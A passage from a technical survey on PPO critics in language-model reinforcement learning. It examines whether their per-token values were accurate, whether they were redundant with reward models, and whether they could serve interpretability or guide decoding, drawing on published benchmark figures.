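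They also argue that rewards in open-ended tasks depend very little on the policy, because an answer earns the same score whichever policy wrote it. That is true of a finished answer, but the value of an unfinished one also depends on how well the policy can complete it. Human comparisons of finished answers contain no information about this, whereas a critic can learn it from the policy's own responses. The argument that the critic is redundant therefore holds for information about reward, which all comes from the human judgements, but not for information about expected return.

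Even for reward content, networks trained on the same data may not be interchangeable. Huang, Wang and colleagues trained a conventional reward model and a global value model on the same judgements and compared them on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. With Llama 3 8B, the reward model was right on 95.5% of easy chat comparisons and the value model on 88.3%. On reasoning, the reward model was right on only 65.4% and the value model on 79.2%. Examining only one of these networks could therefore mislead someone about what the judgements favoured.

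They also compared the global value model with critics from finished PPO runs. On held-out UltraFeedback responses, the global value model ranked the better response higher 68.1% of the time with Llama 3 8B and 64.5% with Mistral 7B. The PPO critics' figures were 60.6% and 57.6%. Guessing would give 50%. On prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the PPO critics' figures were lower, at 57.5% and 53.8%.

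These figures suggest that a PPO critic is a poor guide to what the training judgements favoured. Its values may still have been accurate for its own policy, because a critic learns to predict how one particular policy will fare, and UltraFeedback's responses come from many models. Huang, Wang and colleagues also note that such a critic predicts best for text its policy is likely to write.

### A claim of interpretability from the same source

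The argument of *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* makes the critic redundant, but the paper also claims that token-level values make training more interpretable. If that is right, giving up value models would lose some interpretability that reward models do not provide. The loss would be recoverable, since anyone with the judgements could train another global value model.

The evidence for the claim is an example in which two responses answer the question "As an island, is Beijing located in Asia?" One says that Beijing is not an island, and the other says that it is. The value model gives 0.21 to the word "not" in the correct response, and −0.62 to "is" and −0.48 to "an" in the incorrect one. Huang, Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model rewards the key word and penalizes the mistake.

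The other numbers make this reading doubtful. Both responses begin with the same four tokens, "Beijing is". A model that processes text from left to right should give identical values to identical beginnings, yet the value for "is" is −0.26 in one response and −0.62 in the other. The extra input that describes the policy might explain the difference, but then the values partly reflect that input rather than the words. In the correct response, the value also falls from 0.21 at "not" to −0.46 at "an", even though "not an" is part of the right answer. That is nearly as low as the value for "an" in the wrong answer. The example shows that a value model can give different values to different tokens, but not that a person can tell from those values which words were right.

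### What happened to trained critics

The view that little was lost relies on the reward model still being available. Critics were much less likely to be kept. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) observed, without giving a count, that researchers and developers usually discarded the critic when they saved or released a model trained with PPO. In an announcement the same year, Zheng and colleagues promised reward models and PPO code but did not mention critics, which fits this description.

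Later open projects published more of their materials. Huang and colleagues released trained checkpoints and training metrics from their summarization experiments. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), which trained reasoning models with PPO, released its code, settings, training data and model weights in several sizes. Its rewards came from fixed rules, so there was no reward model for its critic to approximate. It also used no KL penalty, so an accurate critic would predict how likely the policy was to satisfy the rules.

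Releases of this kind make the loss of an original critic less serious. Anyone with a published policy, a set of prompts and a way to compute rewards can train a new critic with the pre-training procedure that Yuan and colleagues describe, which keeps the policy frozen. To recover how the values changed during training, they would also need saved copies of the policy from each stage.

The researchers who examined critics were mostly interested in them as training tools. Huang and colleagues plotted a critic's values for one summary with a final score of 4.50 and linked to the full log. Yuan and colleagues plotted values by token position to diagnose the collapse in response length, and Huang, Wang and colleagues tested how well critics ranked whole responses. *VinePPO* compared values with the results of sampled continuations. These examinations are too few to establish that critics in general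 contained little of interest.

### Finished and unfinished text

Having the reward model also helps less than it first appears to, because it learned only to score finished text. A developer cannot simply read its output at the twentieth token to see how a response was going, as they could with a critic trained to predict from unfinished text.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a reward model could replace the critic. They generated text with a tree search, which explores several possible continuations before choosing each token and uses a network to rate the partial texts. On prompts from HH-RLHF, the policy's responses had an average reward of 1.718 without search, 1.753 when the critic rated the partial texts, and 1.700 when the reward model rated them. In a second task, continuing a text with a given sentiment, the search succeeded less often and produced less fluent text with the reward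 model than with the critic.

The differences on HH-RLHF are small, but both tasks favour the critic, as one would expect from how the two networks learn. The same experiments also limit what one can conclude about the critic, because its values alone were not a good enough guide to the next token. When Liu and colleagues skipped the search, rated the policy's most likely next tokens with the critic, and sampled according to those ratings, the average reward on HH-RLHF dropped to 0.895. This method may have done so badly because it ignores how strongly the policy itself prefers each token.

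Someone who has kept the reward model and the policy can still estimate how well a partial response was going by sampling continuations and scoring them, but this takes far more compute than a single pass of an accurate critic.

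## The view that a cheap window was lost

Seth Herd, who spent about 23 years studying human thought with neural network models of the brain, argued in favor of critics in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, an early 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. He complained that discussions of alignment often fail to distinguish the critic from the actor, the part of a system that chooses actions (in RLHF, the policy). Herd thinks the critic may be a much simpler place to read, and even edit, a system's values.

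### The critic as an interface

The argument starts from animal experiments. If a red light comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse's brain eventually releases dopamine at the light instead of when the food arrives. If food follows only half the time, the light triggers roughly half as much dopamine. A critic's prediction errors behave similarly. Herd extends this to abstract preferences, while admitting that direct data on them are lacking. On this hypothesis, when a person values freedom, the concept of freedom triggers dopamine because the person's critic has learned to associate it with reward. Human "values" would then be close to values in the reinforcement learning sense, which are estimates of future reward.

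If an AI system worked like this, its developers could concentrate on the critic and ignore most of the system's other representations and habits. The critic would show how strongly the system would pursue whatever it was currently representing. Developers could also prompt the system to think about human flourishing, then press what Herd calls a "set value to max" button to strengthen the connections from the active concepts to the critic. This would change the system's behaviour, because the critic's estimates would govern its planning and gradually train its habits.

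The editing half of this proposal does not carry over to RLHF. The critic there did not help choose tokens, so editing it could affect the policy only through further training. With $\lambda$ at 1, the edit would make the critic inaccurate, but the policy's updates would stay correct on average. With a lower $\lambda$, the edit would push the policy until training on actual returns corrected the critic. Herd had other systems in mind, such as the game-playing AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, whose critics share a network with the actor, and was unsure whether ChatGPT used a critic. A follow-up post, *Steering subsystems: capabilities, agency, and alignment* (2023), says that a critic can steer a system that selects actions by the value of their predicted outcomes. A language model that only samples from its policy does not use the critic to choose its output.

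Reading a critic is less demanding, since its forecasts can be informative without controlling anything. But Herd lists interpretability among the problems a critic would leave unsolved, because someone would still have to decode the representations it takes as input.

### The heroin exchange

One reader of the post objected that heroin would excite their reward system, but it would be wrong to say that they prefer heroin. Their aversion to it is learned and stored in the actor, so anyone who studied only their reward circuitry would conclude that they valued heroin highly. The reader added that a critic's signals can lead the learner toward good habits without being what the learner ends up valuing.

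Herd replied that the critic had trained the actor and was therefore "in charge, minus generalization errors". When a person thinks ahead to withdrawal and degradation, the critic also estimates how bad those would be. Herd expected the information to be in both the actor and the critic, though not equally, and thought the critic probably updated faster.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as the critic. The reader's example concerns the response to the drug itself, which is closer to a reward than to a critic's forecast. A critic trained on someone who always refuses heroin would learn the return from refusing. It would have no examples of what happens after accepting, so its value estimate for accepting would be a guess. The same applies to a language model that reliably declines a kind of request, because its critic is rarely trained on responses that comply.

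Herd's exception for generalization errors also matters because those are the errors that concern people who worry that a model has learned to pursue something other than its training reward. If the critic is a guide to the actor except where the actor has generalized unexpectedly, it is least reliable in the cases that most need checking.

### What "uniquely cheap" claims

For language models, the case for the critic is easier to defend as a claim about how little extra work it required. PPO produced the critic as a by-product, and one forward pass gave a number for every token. Training fitted these numbers to the policy's own responses, and a developer who saved the critic along with the policy could read them at any checkpoint. Other sources of information have some of these properties, but on this view only the critic had all of them.

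PPO computes the values during training anyway, so keeping them requires only storage. Huang and colleagues' summarization runs had one million episodes of at most 53 tokens each. At four bytes per value, all the values from such a run would fit in about 200 megabytes. They would cover the policy's whole development, including stages whose weights nobody saved.

"Cheap" here means cheap for a developer who was going to train a critic anyway. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) points out that a separate critic needs a model-sized set of parameters, plus gradients and optimizer states.

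The saved numbers would also need careful records. Some PPO programs rescale the rewards in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, and Liu and colleagues note that the critic then learns values in units that nobody can recover. Other programs adjust the KL coefficient during training and often don't save its final value. A rise in the critic's values from 1.0 to 1.5 between two checkpoints could therefore come from a better policy or from a change of scale. Comparisons within one response are safer, because the same critic produces all the values.

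### What someone would do with the values

A person with a good critic could look for the token where the value jumps and ask what caused the jump. After correcting for the KL penalty at that token, they would replace the token or change earlier text, then run the critic again. Each test takes one pass. The jumps might show a pattern across many responses.

Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarizers copied from the source text. If the critic's value estimate tended to rise when a summary began to repeat a source sentence, and to stay flat when it paraphrased the same sentence accurately, that would suggest that copying led to higher reward. Someone could notice this pattern without having planned to measure copying. They would still have to find out whether the critic was responding to the copying itself or to the accuracy that usually came with it.

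All this assumes that the jumps in the critic's value estimates are real, but *TPPO* (2026) found that on mathematical reasoning a standard critic got the direction of local value changes right only 50.5% of the time, which is about chance.

### A precedent in a video game

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced a critic's values to their causes in a much simpler setting, an agent that plays the game CoinRun. The game's character runs and jumps past buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. They trained the agent with PPO for about two billion timesteps, using a single network that took in a 64-by-64-pixel image and output both action probabilities and a value. The only reward was a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, so the value was in effect the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for time.

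To find out what a value depended on, they used a method called integrated gradients. It scales the activations of one hidden layer up from zero to their actual levels and adds up how much each one changes the output along the way. If $a$ is the list of activations for image $x$ and $F$ is the rest of the network, then

$$V(x) - F(0) = \sum_i a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

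Each term in the sum is the share of the value that the method attributes to one activation. Hilton and colleagues then grouped the activations into a few features and looked at the images that triggered each feature most strongly. Some features detected coins, buzzsaws or enemies. Coins usually raised the value, and hazards usually lowered it.

They also looked for mistakes by searching for unusually large advantages, computed as in RLHF. In one frame, the value jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. In another, it dropped from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network misidentified the crouching player character as a buzzsaw. Both errors lasted one timestep and did not affect the agent's actions.

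As a check, Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw feature from the network's weights. The share of levels that the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. The feature therefore affected the agent's behaviour as well as its value estimates. Making the buzzsaws invisible instead raised the share to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

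This check worked because the actor and critic shared a network. In the separate-network design that OpenAI used from 2020, deleting a feature from the critic would not change the policy's output. The experiment would confirm what the critic relied on but provide no evidence about the policy.

The game's randomly generated levels also helped, because they made recognizing objects useful to the network. When the researchers trained on only 100 levels, the value rose smoothly through each level, apparently because the network had memorized how long the level lasted, and the features focused on irrelevant background objects. Two researchers rated the features of models trained on different numbers of levels, and on average they judged 20% of features interpretable with 100 training levels and 84% with 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and *Understanding RL Vision* calls the proposed link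 between varied training and interpretable features "highly unproven". Using five convolutional layers instead of twelve also helped, by concentrating the object detectors in one layer.

RLHF prompts vary widely, but a reward model's score has no single cause like the coin. It might reflect accuracy, tone, length and much else at once, so a fall in the critic's value estimate has many more possible explanations.

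Even in CoinRun, the attributions could mislead. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall, and its values would be much the same. The attribution to each object would then be weak evidence of which one the agent was heading for. Attribution also gave odd results in frames with extreme values, including the one with the imaginary buzzsaw, and an investigator would most want to explain the sudden changes in value in those frames.

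### Decoding with the critic

In language models, the best evidence that a PPO critic held usable information beyond the reward model comes from Liu and colleagues, who generated text with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. The search runs a number of simulations before choosing each token. The simulations favour tokens that have a high expected return, a high probability under the policy, or few visits from earlier simulations. When a simulation reaches a new partial text, the critic rates it, and the search averages that rating into the value of every earlier point on the path. The search is then most likely to choose the token that the simulations visited most. This gives the critic some of the control over behaviour that Herd had imagined.

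Besides the chatbot task, where the gains were small, they tested three others. The first was to continue a negative text in a positive tone, or the reverse, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. The second was to avoid toxic language, and the third was to write a piece of common-sense knowledge that would help a second model answer a question.

The most detailed analysis covered positive sentiment, using a GPT-2 Large policy and continuations of up to 20 tokens. Lower perplexity, measured with a larger GPT-2 model, indicates more fluent text.

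| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best of several samples, chosen by the critic | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best of several samples, chosen by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Critic rates next tokens, no search | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Search guided by the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Search guided by the critic | 86.7% | 3.42 |

Search with the critic did best on both measures. When people compared the sentiment of its output with that of the plain policy's, they also preferred the search, choosing it 49% of the time and the policy 27%. On the toxicity task, the average toxicity of the worst of 25 samples fell from 0.188 to 0.124. On the knowledge task, question-answering accuracy rose only slightly, from 58.7% to 59.1%.

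The comparison with the reward model bears on whether the critic was redundant. Search guided by the reward model produced 28.6 points of the 34.3-point gain in success rate, or about five sixths, and replacing the reward model with the critic added the other 5.7. Most of the improvement therefore needed only the reward model and a search. The rest is evidence that the critic had learned something useful about unfinished text or about its own policy, though the experiment doesn't show which.

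The critic did no better than random choice at picking the best of several finished continuations, while the reward model raised the success rate by almost 20 points. A likely reason, which Liu and colleagues mention in their appendix, is that PPO does not train the critic's output on a completed text to match the reward. So the critic was useful before the text was complete, and the reward model was useful once it was.

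The original policy had trained for only 100 PPO steps. Another 900 steps brought the policy alone to 86.3%, close to what search with the critic had achieved from the early policy, but with a worse perplexity of 4.12. The early critic's values thus helped search find better continuations that the policy did not yet usually produce, as expected of a network trained to estimate future reward. Those values carry information about the training reward and how to get more of it, but a policy pursuing some other goal could have had an equally helpful critic.

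The search was also slow. Liu and colleagues' simple estimate is that running 50 simulations per token makes it 100 times slower than ordinary sampling, although reusing parts of the tree reduces the slowdown.

### Later uses

They recommended that developers save the critic just before the field stopped training one, and later uses of a policy's own PPO critic seem to be rare. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that search guided by a value model improved the results of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with PPO. That supports combining PPO with value guidance, but it doesn't show that PPO's own critic could have provided the guidance.

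Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) come closer to Liu and colleagues' argument in *Putting the Value Back in RL*. They say that methods without a critic give up a tool that could have checked answers after training. To replace it, they train the policy itself to judge whether a solution is correct, using solutions it writes during reinforcement learning that are already marked right or wrong. The model can then generate many solutions to a problem and give more weight to those it rates highly.

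The rating is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a solution is correct. Sareen and colleagues report that, with many solutions sampled in parallel, their method raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark by over 20% compared with the same reinforcement learning without the added training. But a single rating for a whole solution can't show at which token the solution became more or less likely to be correct, which someone looking for the cause of a change in value would need to know.

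## How accurate the per-token values were

A jump in a critic's values is worth investigating only if the policy's expected reward changed at that token. Researchers can check this by comparing the critic's output with the Monte Carlo value, the average reward of many continuations sampled from that point.

### A critic tested against 256 continuations per step

*VinePPO* reports such a check on DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competition problems from the MATH dataset. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. The KL penalty was in the policy's loss, not the reward, so the true value of a partial solution was the probability that the policy would go on to answer correctly. The researchers split solutions into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation, and sampled 256 continuations from each step to estimate this probability with a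 standard error of at most about 0.03.

PPO's critic estimated values poorly, often giving high values to steps from which the policy nearly always failed and low values to steps from which it nearly always succeeded. The share of correct values, meaning those within 0.05 of the Monte Carlo value, started low and rose to 65% over training.

Even 65% overstates the critic's ability to estimate values, because the outcome was close to settled at most steps. The researchers' own alternative, which estimated each value from nine continuations, was correct 70% to 90% of the time. Nine continuations can give only multiples of one ninth, so these estimates never come within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. They could be correct so often only if the policy was nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail from most steps.

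The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one, meaning the step with the highest Monte Carlo value. The critic's accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from guessing for most of training and improved only slightly. The nine-continuation estimates identified the best step with high accuracy, so the differences between steps were large enough to detect.

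The critic's errors grew as a solution progressed, while the sampled estimates became more accurate. *VinePPO* suggests that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, whereas later steps vary more. Training went through the same problems eight times, so the critic could have memorized how often the policy solved each one. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating values in language-model training, scores critics separately on data they have and have not trained on, because in ordinary PPO a critic sees new data only on the first pass.

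Careless training probably doesn't explain these failures. The researchers had searched over PPO's main settings and chosen a $\lambda$ of 1, so the critic learned directly from final rewards.

### How a critic can explain most of the variance and rank at chance

By a standard measure, the same critic looked good. Explained variance compares a critic's squared errors with the spread of the true values:

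$$EV = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (v_i - \hat v_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the Monte Carlo value, $\hat v_i$ is the critic's value and $\bar v$ is the mean of the Monte Carlo values. A perfect critic has an explained variance of 1, and one that always predicts the mean has 0. *VinePPO* reports that its PPO critics reached 0.7 to 0.9 and interprets this as a sign that they were well trained.

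Suppose a policy solves half of its problems 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time, and a critic outputs the problem's solve rate, 0.05 or 0.95, at every token, regardless of what the policy has written. At the first token this critic is exactly right, so its explained variance is 1. At the last token every solution is either right or wrong, so the true values are 1s and 0s with a variance of 0.25. The critic's mean squared error there is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and its explained variance is 1 − 0.0475/0.25 = 0.81.

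The explained variance of this critic therefore never drops below 0.81. It gives every possible next step the same value, so using its values to pick the best step is no better than chance. Its average error grows from 0 at the first token to 0.095 at the last, similar to the pattern in *VinePPO*. The real critic may have worked differently, but a critic can have high explained variance without having any information about individual steps.

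Other papers compute explained variance against the single reward each response received. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to use tools, reports final figures of 0.79 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter model, on responses held out from training. It evaluates each segment of a response by how much the critic's value changes across it, and argues that higher explained variance makes the sign of that change more reliable. But the imaginary critic scores 0.81 against single rewards even though its values never change within a response, so high explained variance alone does not show that the changes are accurate.

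Explained variance is more useful for deciding whether to keep a critic in training than for studying what the policy has learned. *EVPO* (2026) finds that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether the critic helps or hurts. A critic that only separates easy problems from hard ones removes much of the noise from the policy's updates, but a researcher would learn little from it beyond which problems are hard.

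### Later tests of ranking and direction

*TPPO* found that a standard critic trained on a fixed policy got the direction of local value changes right about half the time. In an ordinary run, where the policy and critic both kept learning, *TPPO* reports that the critic's accuracy fell from 50.34% at the first checkpoint tested to 45.91% at the last. In one response, the policy correctly derived $\sin^2 x = 0$ but then wrongly claimed that $x = 0$ was the only solution. The Monte Carlo value fell by 0.992 across that claim, while the critic's value rose by 0.036.

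Some conventional critics did better. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) sampled several candidate segments for each prompt and checked how often a critic gave the best one its highest value. They compared a conventional critic with a generative one, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a value.

| Candidates | Guessing | Conventional critic | Generative critic |
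|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The conventional critic did better than guessing at every size, but with eight candidates it still missed the best one four times out of five.

*Privy to the Foil* (2026) also finds that a PPO critic's error generally rises along the response, but at the final position the critic ranked pairs of states correctly about 78% of the time. When it had to pick the best of several partial solutions to the same problem at the same stage, it scored about 15% at the final position, on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is always picking the best. So a critic may distinguish many good solutions from bad ones by the end and still be poor at identifying which step made the difference.

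### The final value as a confidence estimate

If the critic is accurate at the end of a response, its last value can be used to estimate whether the answer is right. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. The team, based mainly at ByteDance, trained the model on mathematics with PPO and treated the critic's output at the final token as a probability of success.

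The critic's accuracy was measured by calibration error and AUC. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate, so 0 is ideal. AUC is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher value than an incorrect one, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | Model's accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME, very hard mathematics | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |
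| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 0.070 | 0.909 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.7% | 0.042 | 0.938 |
| SimpleQA, little-known facts | 3.1% | 0.665 | 0.734 |

On BeyondAIME, the critic had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared. GPT-5, which had to state its confidence as a number, had an error of 0.160. A PPO critic can therefore produce accurate probabilities for the kind of task it trained on.

On SimpleQA the model was almost always wrong, so a calibration error of 0.665 means the critic's values averaged about 0.7. The values still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than chance, but they were useless as probabilities. Wu and colleagues also trained a version of the model to state its own confidence. That version was less overconfident, with an error of 0.459, although its AUC was slightly lower, at 0.704. Anyone who applied a critic to prompts unlike its training data would risk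 the same overconfidence.

Even the good results on mathematics are weak evidence that a critic tracks changes within a response. AUC compares answers to different problems, so a critic can score well by recognizing which problems are hard. The imaginary critic that ignores the solution would have an AUC of 0.95 and no calibration error.

### Why the value may not fall at the mistake

Wu and colleagues also looked at the critic's values during a solution, in experiments they call preliminary. The value fell when the text acknowledged a contradiction, when the policy resorted to guessing or listing cases, and when the policy was running out of its token budget with little progress made. The value did not fall at the earlier error that caused the contradiction. It rose when the policy verified a conclusion, but not at the steps that led to that conclusion.

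Their explanation is that the critic predicts whether the final answer will be right, not whether the current step is right. Suppose a policy has a 70% chance of success just before it makes an algebra slip. If it catches nine in ten such slips before relying on them, without lowering its chances, and fails when it misses one, the true value falls only to 0.63. A perfect critic would therefore lower its estimate only slightly after the slip. It would lower its estimate more after a correct but slow method if the policy was likely to run out of tokens.

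This explains the small fall at the mistake, but it explains the large fall at the contradiction less well. A perfect critic's value already reflects the hidden error, because it averages over the ways the policy might continue. Continuations that expose the error will usually have a higher expected reward than those that build on it, so the true value should tend to rise when the contradiction appears.

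The critic probably failed to detect the error at first. If a critic cannot distinguish between partial solutions in a group where 80% are sound and will succeed and 20% contain an error and will fail, its best prediction is 0.8 for all of them, which is well calibrated over the whole group. The value it assigns to a flawed solution can fall only once the text contains a sign of the error that it can recognize, such as a statement that two results conflict.

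Sampled continuations support this explanation, since the values estimated from them fall at the mistake itself, as with the false claim about $x = 0$. In another example, from *VinePPO*, a problem gives $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The policy needed the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$, but it set out to find $f(4)$, and its estimated chance of success fell by 0.6 at that step.

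Accurate values do not always mark mistakes either. In a third solution, the policy was writing $\frac{4+3c}{7} + 2$ as a single fraction. Its estimated chance of success fell by 0.3 when it rewrote 2 as $\frac{14}{7}$ and rose by 0.4 when it combined the numerators. *VinePPO* notes that neither step was meaningfully wrong or insightful. To explain a change in value, one would have to examine the text before it and how the policy tends to continue, as well as the token where the change appears.

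### How λ weakens early values

The $\lambda$ of 0.95 in the older RLHF recipe caused a further problem, and not only for the very long responses that Yuan and colleagues studied. If the discount is 1 and the final score arrives $N$ tokens after the current one, the critic's target is

$$\hat R_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda^{n-1} G_t^{(n)} + \lambda^{N} G_t$$

Here $G_t$ is the full return, which includes the final score. $G_t^{(n)}$ approximates it by adding up the KL penalties for the next $n$ tokens and then using the critic's own value in place of everything that follows.

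With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the full return gets a weight of $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, in the target for a token 50 tokens before the end of the response. The other 92% goes to shorter returns that each end in one of the critic's own estimates. More than half of the total weight goes to estimates from the next 14 tokens. For a token 200 tokens before the end, the weight of the full return is about 0.0035%.

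Information about the final score can reach the early tokens only in stages. Training fits the last values to the score, slightly earlier values to those, and so on back to the prompt over many updates. An error in any value affects the targets for all earlier ones. Even in a 53-token summary, this could make the values of the opening words inaccurate.

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes this problem but makes each target noisier, and it has not been enough to make critics accurate. The critic in *VinePPO* was trained with $\lambda$ at 1 and was still inaccurate. Shan and colleagues tried both remedies from Yuan and colleagues, setting $\lambda$ to 1 and training the critic before the policy, and found them "insufficient for effective value learning".

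The best $\lambda$ for training may be just below 1. Venkatraman and colleagues compared a $\lambda$ of 1 with 0.999888, which gives the final reward about 40% of its full weight at a distance of 8,192 tokens. The lower setting produced considerably higher rewards. However, they changed $\lambda$ only in the policy's advantages, so the result does not show that the critic's values became more accurate.

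### Whether training or design was at fault

Several papers from 2026 propose better critics, and their results help distinguish two possible reasons why conventional critics were inaccurate. Conventional critics may have been able to represent accurate values but were trained badly, or a network that reads the text once and outputs a number may be unable to compute the right value.

*Start Classifying* (2026) argues for the first explanation. It notes that squared error is a statistically valid way to learn an average, even when every reward is 0 or 1, and attributes the trouble to optimization and calibration. Its critic still reads the text once, but assigns a probability to each of 101 bins covering the range of possible values. Training spreads each target over neighbouring bins, and the critic's value is the average of its predicted distribution.

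The researchers compared this critic with a conventional one on partial solutions to AIME 2024 problems, estimating each true value from 256 continuations. The new critic's Brier score, a squared-error measure for probability forecasts, was 19.4% lower overall. Where the true chance of success was above zero but below one half, its score was 0.121, compared with 0.296 for the conventional critic, which was too optimistic about solutions that were likely to fail. Changing the output layer and training target therefore removed much of the error without extra reasoning. But the comparison measured only the level of the values, and values with more accurate levels may still move in the wrong direction.

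The critic in *TPPO* was meant to improve direction. It relies on a fact about a fixed policy with rewards of 0 or 1, which follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\operatorname{logit} V(h_{t+1}) - \operatorname{logit} V(h_t) = \log \frac{P(a_t \mid h_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid h_t, \text{failure})}$$

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. If a token is twice as likely in continuations that will succeed as in those that will fail, it doubles the odds of success, raising a value of 0.50 to 0.67. *TPPO*'s critic therefore outputs a change in the logit at each token and adds up the changes, while a conventional critic predicts each value separately.

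With the policy held fixed, the new critic got the direction of value changes right 52.7% of the time. A conventional critic was right 50.5% of the time with squared error and 50.7% with a classification loss, so changing the loss alone made almost no difference. The new critic's accuracy rose only to 53.9% when the researchers counted only changes distinguishable from sampling noise. Yet policies trained with it scored higher on mathematical reasoning than policies trained with PPO, by 7.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

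Shan and colleagues argue that the critic's design limits how accurate its values can be. A transformer applies a fixed number of layers each time it reads a text. Theorists have shown that such networks, with realistic numerical precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. They have also constructed decision problems whose value functions are as hard as anything in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that P contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, no conventional critic, however large, can compute those values exactly for inputs of every length. But a transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can solve every problem in P.

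This argument concerns the worst case in a constructed family of problems, and the values of ordinary mathematics solutions may be easier to compute. Shan and colleagues therefore tested the idea by training critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one frozen policy, using ten random seeds for each size. The conventional critics had similar errors at every size, while the generative critics had lower errors at every size and became more accurate as their size increased.

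The conventional critics' results also varied sharply from seed to seed, even among networks of the same size. A limit on what the network can represent does not explain that variation, so training must account for part of the error. On familiar problems, the generative critic was only modestly more accurate. Its mean squared error was 0.053, against 0.067 for the conventional critic, or typical errors of 0.23 and 0.26 in a predicted probability. On AIME 2024, which differed more from the training problems, its squared error was about half the conventional critic's.

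Another result from Shan and colleagues shows why judging mathematics well is not enough to make a model a good critic. When they asked GPT-5 to predict the policy's chance of success, its mean squared error was 0.164, which fell to 0.129 when they also gave it the policy's size and average success rate. Their much smaller generative critic, which they had trained on the policy's actual results, reached 0.051 with the same information. The values depended on facts about that particular policy that a stronger model could not infer from one partial solution.

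Venkatraman and colleagues improved the critic by giving it information the policy did not have. In a Sudoku task, where the policy filled in one cell per turn, the critic received the completed grid. In other tasks, it received the correct answer, or other responses to the same prompt with their rewards. Explained variance rose in every task, most in Sudoku.

The Sudoku result supports the idea that conventional critics lacked computing power. The completed grid follows from the puzzle, so a critic with unlimited computation could work it out itself. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle in a single pass to tell whether a move was sound. The same may be true of a long mathematical derivation.

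Old critics thus seem to have had both faults. Their loss, starting values and $\lambda$ all caused errors that better training can reduce. On problems that require long calculations, reading the text only once also seems to be a real limitation. The generative critic relaxes this limitation, but it writes a chain of reasoning for each segment it evaluates, gives no value for individual tokens, and uses about 2.1 times as much compute per training iteration as PPO.

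### Critics trained on human preferences

The Monte Carlo tests in *VinePPO*, *TPPO*, *Start Classifying* and Shan and colleagues' paper all used verifiable rewards. It is uncertain how far their results apply to RLHF critics, which had to predict a reward model's scores. That task may have been easier than in mathematics in one respect, because predicting whether a summary will score highly may not require a long calculation, and a rude tone or a missing main point can be apparent early. But a reward model's score can depend on many features at once, and the older critics often trained with a $\lambda$ of 0.95.

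The evidence from preference-trained critics is less direct. Huang, Wang and colleagues had such critics rank whole responses, and Liu and colleagues used one to guide a search, but neither group measured how accurate the critics' values for partial responses were.

*VRPO* (2025), a method for training critics when the reward signal is noisy, does measure the critic itself, reporting its explained variance and average error. A high explained variance could again come from separating easy prompts from hard ones. The error is the gap between the critic's values and its training targets, which can include the critic's own later estimates. The error could therefore be small because the values agree with one another, even if they are far from the policy's true average return.

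A direct test would compare the critic's values with the average scores of sampled continuations, as *VinePPO* did for mathematics. It would require the critic, the policy from the same point in training, and the reward model, but developers usually discarded the critic.

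## Whether the critic's values concern the goal the policy pursues

A developer whose critic correctly forecast the reward model's scores at every token would know what the training reward favoured and how well the policy was likely to do by that standard, but might still not know what goal the policy was pursuing. A more accurate critic would not help, because PPO trains the critic only on the policy's responses and the rewards those responses receive.

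### Three policies with the same critic

A critic that takes only text as input trains on responses the policy generates, and the policy's token probabilities determine the KL penalties in the returns. The critic's loss does not depend on why the policy has those probabilities.

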